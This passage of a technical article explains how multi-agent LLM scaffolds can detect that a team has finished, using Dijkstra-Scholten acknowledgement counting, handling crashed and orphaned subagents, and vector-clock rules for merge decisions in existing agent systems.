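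Another of the paper's examples has such a limit. Two language models independently read a patient's notes, then exchange verdicts and reconsider until they agree or reach a maximum of R rounds. If they still disagree, the answer is "unknown". The workflow makes at most 2 + 2R model calls and sends 5 + 4R messages, including announcements, which is 12 calls and 25 messages for five rounds. Workflows that a model writes at run time contain no loops unless the developer allows them, so by default they need only the second and third assumptions.

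### When everyone is idle

A team's lead has to determine when the team has finished so that it can report to the user. A team has finished only when all agents are idle and no messages are in transit. Checking only that all agents are idle is not enough, because an agent can send a request and become idle before the request arrives and wakes its receiver. Checking the agents one after another is even less reliable. The lead might find B idle, and then A might send B a request and stop working. The lead would then find A idle while B is busy.

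Existing systems have similar problems. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes experimental agent teams in which each agent automatically notifies the lead when it stops, but a later message from the lead can start it again. According to the guide, the lead sometimes decides the team is finished before all tasks are complete, and agents sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on them.

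OpenClaw, a scaffold that connects agents to chat services, has a component that watches scheduled jobs by tracking their active subagents. If the last active subagent finishes before its successor starts, the component may find none active and go to its fallback, although the work isn't over. It allows a short grace period, but the delay before the successor starts can exceed any fixed period.

### Counting unacknowledged messages

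Dijkstra and Scholten (1980), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, solved this problem by having agents acknowledge every message. Their method applies to work that starts with one message to one agent and spreads from there, as it does when a user sends a request to a lead. Each agent counts the messages it has sent that nobody has acknowledged yet. A simple version has two rules:

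1. An agent that still owes an acknowledgement for the message that woke it acknowledges any further message immediately.
2. It acknowledges the message that woke it only after it has finished its work and its own count is zero.

When the lead acknowledges the user's request, the whole team has finished. The scaffold can send the acknowledgements itself, so they need no model calls.

The table follows a lead with three subagents. They leave their results in shared files, so they send only requests and acknowledgements.

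| Event | Lead's count | Coder's count | Who is working afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sends tasks to Coder and Tester | 2 | 0 | Coder, Tester |
| Tester finishes and acknowledges its task | 1 | 0 | Coder |
| Coder starts Searcher | 1 | 1 | Coder, Searcher |
| Searcher finishes and acknowledges | 1 | 0 | Coder |
| Coder asks Tester to test a change, then becomes idle | 1 | 1 | nobody |
| The request reaches Tester | 1 | 1 | Tester |
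| Tester finishes and acknowledges Coder's request | 1 | 0 | nobody |
| Coder acknowledges Lead's task | 0 | 0 | nobody |

In the fifth row, every agent is idle but a request is in transit. Coder's count is 1, so Coder can't acknowledge its task yet, and Lead can't report to the user until after the last row.

The method never reports completion too early. An agent counts as active until it acknowledges the message that woke it. Arrows drawn to each active agent from whoever woke it form a tree with the user at the root. An agent's count is zero when it acknowledges that message, so no other active agent depends on it and only a leaf leaves the tree. When the lead leaves, no agents remain in the tree, so none are working and no request is in transit.

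The method also eventually reports that the work has ended, provided that every agent sends only finitely many messages and doesn't delay its acknowledgements forever. It doesn't make the work end, so if two agents keep handing a task back and forth, the lead never reports.

A deadlocked team can look finished because its agents have also stopped sending messages. Dijkstra and Scholten thought their method could probably be adapted to detect deadlock, but they preferred to prevent deadlock and didn't pursue the idea. *Termination Detection of Diffusing Computations in Communicating Sequential Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1982) adapts the method to detect either termination or deadlock in networks of processes that communicate by messages. Developers who want to adapt the method for agents can start from TLA+'s *EWD687a* (2021), a public specification that runs in a model checker.

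### Crashed agents and orphans

The method assumes that agents don't crash. If Tester receives Coder's request but crashes before acknowledging it, Coder's count stays at 1 and Lead never reports that the work is done. The method still makes no false report, but the user may wait forever.

A supervisor could acknowledge the request on Tester's behalf, but this has two risks. First, Tester may be slow rather than crashed, and Lead could then report that the team has finished while Tester is still editing files. The supervisor has to stop Tester or wait until its lease expires before acknowledging the request. Second, a crashed agent may have active subagents. If Coder crashes and the supervisor acknowledges its task immediately, Lead may report that the team has finished while Searcher is still working as an orphan, a subagent whose parent has gone. The supervisor has to stop such orphans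 or assign them to another agent before it sends the acknowledgement.

Documentation from the autumn of 2026 shows different approaches to orphans:

| System | When the parent ends first | When a subagent never reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code agent teams | Work inside the lead's process ends with it, but an agent in a separate terminal session may remain until the user closes it | The user corrects the task status or tells the lead to remind the agent |
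| OpenClaw | Cancelling a parent also cancels everything below it | After a time limit, the run no longer counts as active |
| OpenAI agent sessions | The guide gives no rule | The main agent can interrupt it |

Anthropic reduces the problem by preventing agents in a team from creating their own teams. OpenAI warns in its guide that a completed wait action doesn't mean the subagent has finished, so a developer who treats the end of a wait as the end of the work could create an orphan.

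OpenClaw comes closest to Dijkstra and Scholten's tree. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, subagents can create their own subagents up to five levels deep, and results travel up one level at a time, with each parent combining its children's results before it reports. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, a guide from May 2026, adds that if a parent in the middle no longer exists, the result goes to that parent's parent when possible. But delivery is not guaranteed, and restarting OpenClaw's central process can lose reports that are still waiting.

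To avoid waiting forever for a lost report, OpenClaw stops counting an unfinished run after two hours, or after the run's own time limit plus a short grace period if that is longer. It keeps counting the run if it can verify that a process is still responsible for it. A crashed subagent can therefore hold up its parent for about two hours, and a working subagent that OpenClaw can't verify may stop being counted too early. If that subagent's result arrives after the parent has given the final answer, OpenClaw's guidance is for the parent to stay silent, so the user doesn't hear about the result.

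### What an agent knows when it decides

Messages in transit also matter when an agent makes a decision during a run. Bollig's Causal Past Logic extends ZipperGen with rules about what the owner of a branch or loop has learned so far. In the code-merging example, the deciding agent is a Committer, which receives reports from a TestRunner and a Security agent. The Committer may merge only if the latest state it knows of each reviewer satisfies two conditions:

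- the reviewer was examining the same version of the patch that the Committer is about to merge;
- the patch passed, and since then the reviewer has neither reported a failure nor started a new review.

If someone changes the patch after it has passed, the first condition prevents a merge based on the old result. The second uses the operator "since", which refers to the reviewer's own history.

To apply the rule, the Committer has to determine which of two reports is newer, even if they arrive out of order or through another agent. Each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of the latest step it has information about for each agent. Suppose the Committer has information up to the TestRunner's 7th step and receives a message from the Orchestrator, which has information up to the 9th. The Committer adopts the Orchestrator's information about the TestRunner. A report from the 8th step that arrives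 later changes nothing, because 8 is less than 9.

The Committer can merge while a failure report is still in transit, so a developer may want it to request a fresh test result and wait for the answer before merging. But then a crashed TestRunner blocks every merge unless there is a timeout. A rule such as "every agent was idle when I last heard from it" can't show that a team has finished, because that information may be out of date.

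The monitor adds little overhead. In Bollig's measurements, the merge rule took between 0.05 and 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. Those times exclude encoding and sending the messages, but they are short compared with a model call, which usually takes seconds. With 16 conditions in the rule, the extra data grew from 1.1 kilobytes per message for two agents to 17 kilobytes for 32. In the largest test, with eight agents and 128 conditions on 128 different variables, the extra data reached 58 kilobytes per message, and an event took up to 3 milliseconds.

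Bollig also tested whether a coding agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, could write such rules from short descriptions. The agent did two tasks three times each, and all six final workflows returned the expected results. In one run, the agent first applied "since" to the wrong participant's history. ZipperGen accepted the rule because it was valid, and only the agent's own tests revealed the mistake. Neither task required the agent to check that a result belonged to the right version of a patch.
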